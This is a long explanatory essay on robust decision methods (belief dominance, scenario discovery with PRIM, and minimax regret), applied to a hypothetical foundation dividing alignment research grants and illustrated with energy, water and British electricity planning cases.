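A hedge is an investment that gains when another one loses. The last two rows of the table show one. A foundation that puts 30 percent of its budget into A and the rest into C does slight harm in a race. If it moves a tenth of its budget from C to B, the portfolio does some good in every future, even though B can do more damage than anything else in the table.

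Now suppose a second team offers another training method, project D, with payoffs of +9, −4 and −1. A foundation worried about A would not be safer splitting its money evenly between A and D, because the split would yield 10.5, −3.5 and −0.5, which is worse than A alone in all three futures. D's worst result is milder than B's, but D doesn't hedge against A's failure because it fails in the same future and for the same reason.

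Investors usually summarize this with the correlation between two projects' results, on a scale from −1 to +1. If two projects' results vary by the same amount, σ, and have a correlation of r, then an even split between them varies by

σ × √((1 + r) / 2)

Splitting the money doesn't reduce the variation when the correlation is +1. It reduces the variation by 29 percent when the correlation is zero and eliminates it when the correlation is −1.

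Under deep uncertainty, people can disagree about the correlation because it depends on how likely each future is. If the three futures are equally likely, A and B have a correlation of 0.46. An adviser who rules out hidden faults gets +1, since both projects do worse in a race than when tests work. One who rules out the future where tests work gets −1, since A does better where B does worse. The foundation is better off reading the table row by row and asking how each project would do in the futures that hurt the others, which doesn't require knowing the odds.

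The mix that does some good in every future gains 4.8 units when tests work, compared with 12 for A alone. Regret analysis is one way to decide how much of A's larger gain to give up for safety.

### What energy planners did with the same problem

The closest precedent comes from energy research. In *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020) asked how a government should divide research money among clean technologies when experts disagree about what the money will achieve. They considered five technologies (solar power, nuclear power, carbon capture, liquid biofuels and electricity from plant matter), each at a low, medium or high level of funding, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible portfolios.

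Teams at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts and the Italian institute FEEM had separately asked experts how far research would lower the cost of each technology. The experts' answers gave three conflicting sets of probabilities. Baker and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations of costs and efficiencies and ran each through GCAM, a model of the economy, energy and climate, to estimate the cost of limiting global warming to about 2°C. They could then calculate the expected cost of every portfolio under each team's probabilities.

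Instead of averaging the teams, they discarded every portfolio that was beaten by another. Portfolio x beats portfolio y if it does at least as well according to all three teams and better according to at least one. They call this belief dominance. Only 13 of the 243 portfolios survived, including these:

| Portfolio | Research spending per year | Expected total cost: Harvard | FEEM | Massachusetts |
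|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $47 million | $22.7 trillion | $25.4 trillion | $15.1 trillion |
| 5 | $78 million | $21.5 trillion | $24.2 trillion | $16.2 trillion |
| 12 | $239 million | $21.3 trillion | $22.7 trillion | $20.0 trillion |

Portfolio 12 is the cheapest by the Harvard and FEEM figures, and portfolio 1 is the cheapest by the Massachusetts figures. Portfolio 5 isn't the cheapest by any of the three, but its cost is never much higher than the lowest.

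The most useful result is that all 13 surviving portfolios gave high funding to electricity from plant matter and at least medium funding to nuclear power. A government could therefore start on both right away, whichever experts it believed, and focus debate on solar power and biofuels, where the portfolios differed most. If new evidence rules out one of the three sets of probabilities, a choice that all the surviving portfolios share remains a good one, though a fourth team with very different views could still change that.

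Baker and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and it depends on one climate-economy model and one temperature target. *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust* (Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff, 2023), also a proof of concept, extended the approach to disagreement about the effects of climate change as well as about technology.

If the foundation tried belief dominance on its own three projects, treating each future as the belief of one adviser, it would learn very little. C beats leaving the money unspent, and A beats D, but no way of dividing the whole budget among A, B and C beats any other. This is because there are probabilities for the three futures, about 23, 48 and 29 percent, at which all three projects have the same expected payoff of about 1.3 units. Moving money between them then leaves the expected total unchanged, so any move that gains in one future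 must lose in another.

The energy planners faced an easier disagreement because their experts differed about how much good a research program would do, and a failed program would mostly waste its budget. The foundation's advisers disagree about which projects do harm, so there is less they can all agree on.

The same difference undermines the popular advice to diversify fully across all the options when nobody can make a quantitative forecast. *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is often right until more information arrives, which makes sense for solar panels and batteries. In alignment, giving a third of the funding to each of A, B and C would lose 1.7 units if faults stay hidden, and including every available project would mean including D.

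### What exists for AI

Nobody appears to have completed an analysis of this kind for a portfolio of alignment grants. Gan comes closest, with a model of how one AI company should divide its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The model starts from respective shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent and a scenario in which the company reaches AI better than the top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way.

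Gan then supposes that a regulator has to fix the shares before knowing which of 13 possibilities describes safety research. These differ in things such as how productive the research is and whether it also advances capabilities (spillover). The regulator picks the shares that minimize its largest possible shortfall compared with what it would have chosen had it known. In the ten cases without spillover, not knowing adds almost no risk, at most 0.28 percentage points in the main version of the model. With spillover, it adds between 7.2 and 10.7 points, because spillover changes how much customers lose and how fast AI arrives, and therefore which shares are feasible.

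This suggests that it is worth paying to learn about spillover before most other things a funder could study. But the result comes from one scenario with assumed risks, and a grant-making foundation has less control than a regulator that can set a company's shares.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends stress-testing AI companies' safety policies across hundreds of plausible futures. It also proposes a public registry where companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for responding to particular scenarios. The registry could help the foundation specify how developers would respond, which is the vaguest entry on its first list. But Mengesha expects companies to resist firm commitments because vagueness gives them room to bargain.

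Advocates of these methods have also sketched a simulation of AI governance in which governments, companies and users each follow their own rules, and a computer searches tens of thousands of possible futures for policies that work across many of them. They describe the kinds of variables the model would include but leave building it to others.

### Working without a validated model

A skeptic could say that all this is arithmetic on made-up numbers. Aircraft engineers trust their simulations because they have compared them with real flights, but nobody can compare a model of AI catastrophe with real catastrophes. The existing models also don't fit together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which draws lessons from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, calls practical risk modeling in AI "fragmented".

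RAND argues that a model used for stress-testing needs to produce a wide variety of plausible futures rather than predict what will happen, and that the most dangerous error is to leave out an important future. It therefore advises planners to include doubtful futures, see which ones affect the decision, and then debate only whether those are plausible.

In the three-project example, suppose the foundation had never thought of hidden faults and had only the first two columns of the table. B would then beat C in both futures and do no harm in either. The foundation would drop C, and if it were cautious, it might give all its money to B, which would do the most damage if faults stayed hidden.

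A wrong equation is harder to notice than a missing future. If the equations have developers releasing the same systems whatever an audit reports, no detection rate can make the auditing tool harmful in the model, so the foundation could run a million futures and still be reassured about B. A computer can vary the numbers, but someone who distrusts the project has to supply the equation under which it backfires.

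Including doubtful futures also has a drawback: a far-fetched story in which theoretical work does 50 units of harm could scare a cautious funder away from the safest project on the list. RAND relies on people to throw out such stories when they turn out to be decisive, so the method still depends on human judgment. RAND also concedes that its method can't prove one plan better than another in every possible future, and that there is no accepted standard for judging the software that generates the futures.

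Even so, an unvalidated model can show which disagreements matter to a decision. Gan's main question was whether extra computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Lowering the probability of catastrophe, which people argue about most, from 75 percent to 25 didn't change the answer. The answer did change with how quickly extra AI services lose their value to customers, an assumption few people would think to argue about, and with the share of computing that already goes to capability research. Above about 64 percent, capability research is the better source in the model. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply a share of at least 73 percent, although that figure includes free users and internal use.

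Parts of a model can also be checked even if the whole cannot. Trancik and colleagues recommend hindcasting, which means fitting a model to older data and seeing how well it predicts what came next. In energy, the first such comparisons found that models fitted to past data did better than expert surveys. Alignment lacks energy's long records of costs and performance, but the foundation could try a crude version. It could set the model's relationships using only what people knew in 2017, when OpenAI's work on human feedback began, and see whether any plausible settings lead to a product with 100 million users. If none do, the model is too optimistic about spillover, and the foundation should fix it before using it to judge project A.

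## Scenario discovery: finding the futures in which a portfolio does harm

The foundation's safest-looking mix so far puts 30 percent of the budget into the training method (A), 10 percent into the auditing tool (B) and 60 percent into theory (C). It did some good in all three futures, but none of them combined a race between developers with hidden faults. Suppose that in such a future A loses 3 units, B loses 7 and C gains 1. The mix then does harm:

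(0.3 × −3) + (0.1 × −7) + (0.6 × 1) = −1.0

Somebody had to think of that combination before the foundation could test it. A model with ten uncertain factors, each with five possible values, has almost 10 million combinations, too many to check by hand. In scenario discovery, a computer simulates a large sample of futures, and an algorithm searches for the few conditions that most of the bad ones share.

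### The Robust Decision Making cycle

Scenario discovery is one step in Robust Decision Making, the method behind RAND's terrorism insurance study. In a chapter of Marchau and colleagues' book, Lempert traces the method to arguments at RAND in the 1980s. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British fleet needed about two months to get there. Analysts who distrusted RAND's combat simulations challenged their colleagues to predict the war before the fleet arrived. The colleagues declined, saying the models were useful for insight rather than prediction. Lempert thinks the skeptics asked the wrong question, because a model that can't predict a war might still help a commander decide which forces to bring.

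The method that grew out of these arguments is a cycle:

1. Frame the choice. The people involved fill in the four XLRM lists.
2. Run many futures. Analysts score one plan in each of them.
3. Find where the plan fails. This is scenario discovery.
4. Compare remedies. The group looks at how much each change to the plan would help in the bad futures and what it would cost in the good ones.
5. Repeat. The group tests the revised plan in the same way, often with new futures that somebody suggested along the way.

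Analysts vary all the factors together in the second step because a plan can survive each threat separately and still fail when two coincide. MEDIATION's *Robust Decision Making*, a briefing on climate adaptation, describes Dessai and Hulme's study of water supply in the east of England. They mostly varied the climate uncertainties one at a time and found the existing 25-year plan robust. When they combined several uncertainties, they found extreme conditions in which the region would need further investment.

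### How the algorithm finds a box

Suppose the foundation builds a model with ten uncertain factors. For example, spillover can range from 0 to 50 percent of a project's result, and audits can detect from 10 to 90 percent of unsafe systems. The computer draws 1,000 futures, and the 30–10–60 mix does harm in 200 of them.

With only two factors, the foundation could plot the futures on a sheet of paper, color the harmful ones red and draw a rectangle around the reddest area. With ten factors it needs an algorithm, and the rectangle becomes a box, meaning a set of upper and lower limits on some of the factors. Analysts usually use the patient rule induction method, or PRIM, which the statisticians Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It works like this:

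1. Sample the futures. Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, notes that analysts facing deep uncertainty typically give every value in a factor's range the same chance. Many use Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each range into as many equal slices as there are futures and takes one value from each slice, so that no part of a range goes untested.
2. Mark the failures. Here, a future is a failure if the portfolio's payoff is below zero.
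3. Start with a box around all the futures.
4. For each factor, work out what would happen if the box lost a thin slice at the top or bottom of its range, typically 5 or 10 percent of the remaining futures. Remove the slice that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
5. Repeat until the box holds some minimum number of futures, such as 5 percent of the original sample.
6. Try adding thin slices back, and keep any that don't lower the share of failures.

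In the foundation's model, a 5 percent slice is at first 50 futures. Three of the possible first cuts are:

| Slice removed | Harmful futures lost | Harmful share of the remaining 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest spillover | 1 | 20.9% |
| Highest audit detection | 3 | 20.7% |
| Latest arrival of advanced AI | 9 | 20.1% |

The algorithm makes the first of these cuts and then compares all the slices again. After 37 cuts, 150 futures remain, all with spillover above 30 percent and audit detection below 40 percent. The method is called "patient" because each cut is small, so a poor early choice does little damage.

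Yes-or-no factors can spoil this patience. Suppose one factor is whether companies publish their audit results, and 60 of the 500 futures in which they publish are harmful. The algorithm can't shave a thin slice off a yes-or-no factor, so it has to consider removing all 500. That would raise the harmful share to 28 percent, much more than any thin slice could, but would throw away 60 harmful futures at once. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, tested a rule that corrects for this:

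score of a cut = (failure share after − failure share before) / number of futures removed

Under this rule, the large cut gains 0.016 percentage points for each future removed and the thin, low-spillover slice gains 0.019, so the algorithm chooses the slice. The most widely used software now applies the improved scoring by default.

### Coverage and density

The foundation can sort its 1,000 futures by whether they are harmful and whether they fall inside the box:

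| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the box | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Outside the box | 80 | 770 | 850 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Two ratios describe how good the box is:

- coverage = failures inside the box / all failures = 120 / 200 = 60%
- density = failures inside the box / all futures inside the box = 120 / 150 = 80%

Coverage of 60 percent means 80 of the harmful futures fall outside the box. Density of 80 percent means the portfolio does harm in four out of five futures inside the box, compared with one in five overall. Coverage and density correspond to recall and precision in machine learning, as the lecture *Scenario discovery* (2025) points out.

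Raising one measure usually lowers the other. The algorithm keeps every box it passes through on the way down, so the foundation can choose among them:

| Futures in the box | Harmful | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 156 | 78% | 60% |
| 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
| 60 | 57 | 28.5% | 95% |

The best box depends on how it will be used. A foundation that wants a warning list should prefer the largest box, because it misses the fewest harmful futures. If the foundation intends to impose burdensome conditions on a research team whenever the limits apply, it should prefer a smaller box with fewer false alarms.

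A box also has to be simple enough to discuss in a meeting. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) repeats the advice to use at most three or four boxes, each with limits on two or three factors. The paper acknowledges that there is no good measure of interpretability, so analysts usually just count the limits.

### Testing which limits matter

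The algorithm keeps adding limits even when they only fit chance variation. Suppose one more cut removes the futures in which advanced AI arrives latest. The box shrinks to 142 futures, 116 of them harmful, and density rises from 80 percent to 81.7. If arrival dates made no difference, 142 futures drawn at random, each with an 80 percent chance of being harmful, would include at least 116 harmful ones about a third of the time. Because chance could so easily explain the gain, the foundation should drop that limit.

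In a 2010 study, Bryant and Lempert looked for the conditions under which it would be unacceptably expensive for the United States to get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, as had been proposed. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a free software package, reruns the search on their data, in which 89 of 882 futures were failures. The chosen box limited four of the nine uncertain factors and had 75 percent coverage and 77 percent density.

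Three of the limits described a shortage of cheap plant material for fuel, a high price for the backup supply, and drivers who barely cut back when fuel prices rise. The fourth was on the cost of producing the biofuel. When the algorithm ran again on ten random resamples, the first three factors appeared every time and production cost appeared nine times. But a separate significance test gave a 16 percent probability that the production cost limit was a fluke, compared with far less than 1 percent for each of the others. The tutorial drops that limit, which simplifies the description, raises coverage slightly to 76 percent, and lowers density only a little, to 72 percent.

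The two tests disagreed about production cost, so dropping it was a matter of judgment. A foundation in the same position could ask whether anybody would act on the extra limit; if nobody would, the simpler box is better.

### What a funder can do with the box

The foundation now knows that its mix is most vulnerable when large spillover and poor audits occur together. One remedy is to change the mix. It could move all of B's money and a third of A's into theory:

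| Portfolio | Tests work, mild competition | Race | Hidden faults | Race and hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% A, 10% B, 60% C | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 20% A, 80% C | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The new mix does some good in all four futures but gives up a third of the gain when tests work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the box is. Lempert recommends plotting each plan's performance against that probability, which the advisers can do with two averages for each mix. Suppose the original mix averages +2 units outside the box and −1 inside, and the new one averages +1.5 and +0.2. If q is the probability that the real future lies inside the box, then

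- original mix: 2 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 2 − 3q
- new mix: 1.5 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 1.5 − 1.3q

The new mix is better if q is above 29 percent, so the advisers need to agree only on whether q is above that figure.

If they can't, the foundation could pay for research on the two factors. Harm in the box requires both conditions, so finding that either one doesn't hold is enough to rule it out. If a study found that audits detect well over 40 percent of unsafe systems, the foundation could stop worrying about this box, whatever the spillover. It should therefore start with whichever factor is cheaper to study, provided that a bad result would lead it to change the budget.

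A third option is to attach conditions to a grant, which doesn't change the mix. The foundation could require A's team to delay publishing details that would help competitors. Suppose this keeps spillover below 30 percent in half of the box's 150 futures, and those 75 futures are then harmful as often as futures outside the box. About 7 of them would be harmful instead of 60, so the total number of harmful futures would fall from 200 to about 147. For B, the condition could be an independent test of the audit's miss rate.

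Whichever remedy it prefers, the foundation should run the changed portfolio through all 1,000 futures again, including those where the original did well. A publication delay, for example, might keep a useful safety method from developers who would have used it responsibly.

### The Inland Empire water plan

One early practical use of scenario discovery was in planning for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on pumping 75 percent more groundwater and recycling more than six times as much wastewater by 2025. The agency was confident that the plan would work if the climate stayed as it had been, but it had not considered climate change. Lempert and Groves at RAND published their analysis of the problem in *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (2010).

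An earlier summary, RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008), describes how the team ran the plan through 200 futures in a simulation of the region's water. A future was a failure if supplying water and covering shortages cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20 percent above what the agency expected. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them. Of six uncertain factors, three separated most of the failures from the successes:

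- rain and snowfall dropped by at least 10 percent;
- the amount of rain soaking into the groundwater basin dropped by at least 3 percent;
- climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

The plan was likely to become too expensive only if all three happened together. Lempert and colleagues report that the agency responded by speeding up its recycling program and expanding a scheme that stores water from wet years for use in dry ones. It also planned to compare supply with demand every five years and take further action, such as capturing more stormwater, if the margin became too small. These changes reduced the number of failures from about 120 to 25.

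Most of the improvement came from the five-year checks, which would have cut the failures to about 30 without any of the immediate changes. Adopting every improvement at once would have removed almost all the failures, but RAND acknowledged that this could use up a good deal of staff time and political goodwill. The model had no good figures for either, so the agency had to weigh them itself.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency kept using this kind of analysis. Its later water plan, *2015 IRP* (2015), includes a section on lessons from climate simulations and another RAND memo on climate resilience. Planners have also used Robust Decision Making elsewhere, including on the Colorado River.

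### The share of failures is not a probability

The 60 percent failure rate for the Inland Empire plan covers only futures in which rain and snowfall decline, so it isn't the overall chance that the plan would fail. The climate models that RAND used also allowed for winter rain and snowfall to increase by about 10 percent. The plan did well in wetter futures, so including them would have lowered the failure rate. In a later summary, Lempert and colleagues call the 200 cases "statistically representative" and don't mention that wetter futures were excluded.

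The foundation's figure of 20 percent has the same weakness. The foundation's box contains 15 percent of the futures only because of the ranges someone chose for spillover and detection. If the sample had included 300 futures from the box instead of 150, about 240 of them would have been harmful, along with 66 of the other 700. The share of harmful futures would have risen from 20 percent to 31 percent, and the box's coverage from 60 percent to 78 percent, with no change to the portfolio. Density would have stayed at 80 percent, but it would have changed if the extra futures had come mostly from one corner of the box.

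When comparing the two mixes, the advisers therefore have to estimate q using their own judgment, not derive it from the 15 percent. Each adviser could also assign their own probabilities to the 1,000 futures and recalculate the results without rerunning the model. If the safer mix comes out ahead under every adviser's probabilities, they can agree on it even if they still disagree about the probabilities.

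A small sample causes a different problem, because the box may depend on which futures the computer happened to draw. Arzamasov found that boxes from few runs were largely random. He trains a faster model to imitate the simulation, uses it to label many more futures, and runs the box search on those. In tests, this reduced the number of simulations needed by 75 percent on average. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes another approach, running extra simulations near the edges of the box, where the exact limits are most in doubt.

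More data doesn't always help, because the algorithm takes the best slice at each step without looking ahead and can miss a better final result. *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* (Kwakkel and Cunningham, 2016) addresses this by running the search many times on random parts of the data. The foundation's model would probably be simple enough to run 100,000 futures overnight, so the foundation would have little need for a faster approximation of it, but should still repeat the search.

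### Choosing what counts as failure

The Inland Empire agency defined failure as a 20 percent cost overrun. A 10 percent threshold would have produced at least as many failures, and perhaps a different set of conditions that lead to them. Choosing a threshold is harder for the foundation, because its threshold of zero treats a portfolio that slightly raises the risk of catastrophe the same as one that raises it greatly. Suppose only 40 of its 200 harmful futures involve a loss of more than 2 units, and 35 of those 40 have audit detection below 20 percent. A foundation mainly concerned about severe harm should then focus on the audits, even though spillover helps explain the full set of 200.

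The simplest check is to repeat the search with several thresholds and see which factors recur. Analysts can also combine measures. *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) presents a study of Sacramento's transport plan in which a future was a success only if the plan met its goals for mobility, equity and greenhouse gas emissions. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen adapted the algorithm to handle more than two kinds of outcome at once, such as benefit, slight harm and severe harm. Running a separate search for each kind is easier but can produce overlapping boxes, so a future in the overlap appears to belong to two categories.

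### Factors outside the model

An algorithm can only put limits on factors that vary in the model, so a search with audit detection fixed at 90 percent could not have found the combination that causes most of the harm.

The 80 harmful futures outside the box are worth a second search, since they may share a different cause. A second search doesn't always work. In the biofuel data, the first box left 21 failures among 787 futures, and the algorithm found no useful second box. Such leftovers can mean that several rare combinations cause failures, but they provide no evidence about factors that nobody included.

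People have to find the factors that the model leaves out. Lempert's chapter describes a technique that RAND developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners list a written plan's load-bearing assumptions, those that would make the plan fail if wrong, including unstated ones. They then ask which of these could prove false during the plan's lifetime. A separate group, or red team, can also try to defeat the plan. For the foundation, a good red team would include the adviser who most dislikes the disputed project and an engineer from an AI company who knows how quickly competitors copy published work. Anything plausible that they suggest goes into the model as a new factor or equation before the next round.

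### Shapes that a box misses

The edges of a box run parallel to the factors' axes, so it fits badly when harm depends on a trade-off between factors. ter Horst and colleagues tested this by hiding a tilted rectangle of failures among 10,000 simulated points and blurring its edges. They compared PRIM with two kinds of decision tree, which repeatedly split the data in two:

| Method | Regions found | Coverage | Density |
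|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Ordinary decision tree | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Decision tree with slanted cuts | 2 | 80% | 84% |

The slanted cuts improved the result only a little on a tilted rectangle, a shape they should have suited, and they produced rules that are hard to explain, such as a weighted sum of two factors staying below some number. When the failures formed a barbell, PRIM found the two ends with 93 percent density but missed the bar between them, so its coverage was 68 percent. The researchers concluded that PRIM is still the best choice for scenario discovery. They tested only two simple shapes in two dimensions, though, and PRIM could do worse on a real model.

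Another option is to rotate the data before the search, so that a slanted edge becomes a straight one. The resulting limits again apply to mixtures of factors. The foundation might do better to choose a mixture that already means something. In the simple formula for leaked research, a dollar does net harm when

(ρ × k) / ((1 − ρ) × a) > 1

with ρ again the share that leaks, k the harm per leaked dollar and a the good per safety dollar. The border between help and harm is a curved surface if the model treats these as three factors, and no single box can follow it. If the foundation gives the algorithm the whole ratio as one factor, a single limit describes the border exactly. When nobody knows which factors trade off against each other, plotting the harmful futures two factors at a time will often reveal a slanted edge that the list of limits conceals.

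## Regret: comparing each portfolio with the best choice in hindsight

Every change that made the foundation's portfolio safer also gave up part of the large benefit that the training method (A) would bring if safety tests work. Scenario discovery identifies the futures in which a portfolio does harm, but not how much benefit is worth giving up to avoid that harm. Regret analysis counts both harm and missed benefit as losses. In each future, it compares a portfolio with the one the foundation would have chosen if it had known that future was coming.

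The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the idea in 1951:

regret of a portfolio in a future = best payoff available in that future − the portfolio's payoff

In any given future, regret is zero for the portfolio that turns out best and positive for any that does worse. A funder using the minimax regret rule picks the portfolio whose largest regret in any future is smallest. A funder using the maximin rule picks the portfolio whose worst payoff is highest, which ignores missed benefits. Both rules can be used without assigning probabilities to the possible futures.

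### Choosing a single project

In the three-project example, the best available payoffs are 12 if tests work (from A), 4 in a race (from the auditing tool, B) and 2 with hidden faults (from theory, C). Subtracting each project's payoff from these gives its regrets:

| Project | Tests work, mild competition | Race | Hidden faults | Largest regret | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 2 | 7 | −3 |
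| B | 6 | 0 | 9 | 9 | −7 |
| C | 11 | 3 | 0 | 11 | 1 |

The minimax regret choice is portfolio A, which increases the risk of catastrophe in a race. The maximin choice is C, which never does harm but misses 11 units of benefit if tests work.

The two rules disagree because minimax regret treats a unit of missed benefit as being as bad as a unit of harm. If the foundation gave each unit of harm a weight of w, A's regret in a race would be 4 + 3w. This exceeds C's regret of 11 when w is above 2⅓, so a foundation that considers harm three times as bad as an equal amount of missed benefit should prefer C under either rule.

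Maximin has its own weakness when one future is terrible whatever anyone does. Suppose the foundation scored projects by the total probability of a catastrophe instead of the change in it. Let one unit be a tenth of a percentage point, and let the probability without a grant be 5 percent if tests work, 20 percent in a race and 60 percent with hidden faults. Hidden faults are then the worst case for every project, with a probability of 60 percent under A, 60.7 under B and 59.8 under C. Maximin would pick C because it lowers that probability by 0.2 percentage points, even if A could eliminate the risk when tests work. Scoring by total probability doesn't change the regrets, because the probability without a grant cancels out when projects are compared within the same future.

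Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared decision rules by giving three options random costs between 0 and 1 in two equally likely futures. Minimax regret led to an average cost of 0.329, slightly lower than the 0.343 from picking the option with the lowest worst cost. A blind choice averaged 0.5.

### Dividing the budget

The foundation can lower its largest regret by splitting the money. With shares a, b and c for the three projects, the regrets of a mix are:

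- tests work: 6b + 11c
- race: 7a + 3c
- hidden faults: 2a + 9b

In this example, the largest regret is smallest when the regrets in all three futures are equal. If one were higher than the others, the foundation could lower it by moving a little money to the project that does best in that future. Setting the regrets equal gives 7a = 6b + 8c and 9b = 5a + 3c. Since the shares add up to 1, the solution is about 49 percent for A, 33 percent for B and 18 percent for C. The regret is then 3.96 in every future, well below the largest regret of 7 from funding only A.

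But the payoff with hidden faults is 2 − 3.96, or about −2. The foundation would have minimized its largest regret by choosing a mix that makes a catastrophe more likely in one of its three futures. A funder who won't accept that has to add a separate condition that no listed future may have a payoff below zero:

- race: −3a + 4b + c ≥ 0
- hidden faults: −7b + 2c ≥ 0

The payoff is always positive when tests work, so that future needs no condition. It is, however, where a mix cautious enough to meet the other two has its largest regret, so the foundation wants as much of A as the conditions allow. To offset B's losses when faults stay hidden, each dollar for B needs $3.50 for C. In a race, those $4.50 together offset the losses from $2.50 of A. The best mix is therefore 5/14 for A, 2/14 for B and 7/14 for C:

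| Goal | A | B | C | Payoff if tests work | Payoff in a race | Payoff with hidden faults | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst payoff | 0% | 8% | 92% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 10.6 |
| Smallest largest regret | 49% | 33% | 18% | 8.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 3.96 |
| Smallest largest regret with no harm | 36% | 14% | 50% | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 6.36 |

The no-harm condition makes the outcome 2.4 units worse if tests work and about 2 units better if faults stay hidden. It improves the outcome on average only if hidden faults are at least 1.2 times as likely as working tests, so an adviser who thinks hidden faults are unlikely could reasonably call it too strict. A foundation might still want the condition, for instance because it thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

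The condition also covers only the futures on the list. If a race and hidden faults occurred together, a combination that scenario discovery tested, the no-harm mix would lose 1.6 units. If the condition covered that future too, the foundation would put a quarter of its budget in A and the rest in C, and its largest regret would be 8.25.

### How a rejected proposal can change the choice

Suppose another team proposes project E, a quick safety filter that hurried companies would actually install. It is worth +7 in a race. When tests work it is worth −1, because it crowds out better methods, and with hidden faults it is worth −8, because companies trust it too much. The best available payoff in a race rises from 4 to 7, which adds 3 to the other projects' regrets in that future:

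| Project | Largest regret without E | Largest regret with E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 9 |
| C | 11 | 11 |
| E | – | 13 |

E has the largest regret, so the foundation rejects it. But the foundation now prefers B to A, although neither has changed. The best mix also shifts toward B. It still gives E nothing, but B's share grows from 33 to 54 percent, and the loss with hidden faults grows from 2 units to 3.4.

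Officials might accept this if they expect critics to ask later why they hadn't funded E. A foundation trying to reduce risk has less reason to, because E's existence doesn't affect what A or B would achieve. Applicants could also exploit the rule by submitting an otherwise hopeless project with a very high payoff in one future, just to make a rival look worse.

The fault is hard to repair. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a rule continuously combines the regrets of three or more options, and its ranking of any two never depends on the others, it amounts to maximizing expected value under some set of probabilities. The connection is that

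expected regret = expected best payoff − expected payoff

The expected payoff of the best choice in hindsight is the same whichever portfolio the foundation picks, so the portfolio with the lowest expected regret also has the highest expected payoff. A funder who doesn't want irrelevant proposals to change its choice therefore has to assign probabilities, which minimax regret was supposed to make unnecessary.

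Applying minimax regret to each grant separately can also lead to different choices than applying it to the whole budget. Suppose two identical grants each have a regret of 3 in one future if a foundation makes them, and a regret of 4 in another future if it doesn't. A foundation that considers them separately will make both, since 3 is less than 4. If the first future arrives, the foundation's total regret is 6. Making only one grant would limit the total to 3 in the first future and 4 in the second, so a funder should apply the rule to the whole portfolio.

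### How the list of futures brings probabilities back

Anderson and Zachary also show that when a funder can divide a budget freely, the number of futures that determine the best mix is at most the number of projects. If the foundation scored its mixes of A, B and C in 1,000 simulated futures, at most three of those futures would determine the best mix. Adding one extreme future could change that mix, even though adding hundreds of moderate ones would not.

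Deciding whether to list an extreme future means judging how likely it is. If the foundation left out hidden faults, B's largest regret would fall from 9 to 6 and B would beat A, so an adviser who argues that hidden faults are too far-fetched to include is in effect arguing for B.

By adopting the 49–33–18 mix, the foundation also acts as if it believed the probabilities found earlier (23, 48 and 29 percent), even if none of its advisers does. A funder maximizing expected value would split its money among all three projects only at those probabilities, where the projects have equal expected value.

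### Least worst regret in British electricity planning

British planners have used minimax regret for more than a decade under the name "least worst regret". For example, they use it to decide how much generating capacity to secure through auctions, in which power plants compete for payments to be available in a future winter. National Grid, which then ran the electricity system, calculated a different target for each of many scenarios. The EMR Panel, a group of experts advising the government, suggested using least worst regret to choose one.

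Each target has two costs. In the 2015 analysis, an extra megawatt of capacity cost £49,000, and each megawatt-hour that customers went without cost £17,000. Extra capacity was therefore worth buying in any scenario with more than about 2.9 hours of shortage over the winter. Kvekvetsia (2024) reproduces National Grid's simplified version of the 2016 decision, with these regrets in millions of pounds:

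| Scenario | 51 GW | 52.8 GW | 53.8 GW | 55.6 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm weather | 0 | 40 | 82 | 167 |
| Base case | 83 | 0 | 13 | 79 |
| Cold weather | 245 | 22 | 0 | 34 |
| 2.8 GW of expected capacity fails to appear | 1,075 | 262 | 83 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 1,075 | 262 | 83 | 167 |

The rule selects 53.8 gigawatts. Deleting the base case and cold weather scenarios from the table would not change any figure in the last row, so the planners' central scenario had no influence on the choice.

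The choice was still reasonable. If the other three scenarios are equally likely, 53.8 gigawatts has a lower expected cost than 52.8 as long as the missing-capacity scenario has more than about a 6 percent chance of occurring. A planner could defend or dispute that figure, but the regret table doesn't include it.

Anderson and Zachary found the same pattern in the 2015 decision. National Grid had examined 5 main scenarios and 14 minor variations, but two of the minor variations alone determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. After they presented this finding, National Grid examined it thoroughly in its 2017 report, and that year's recommendation held up. In 2021 the government's expert panel was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

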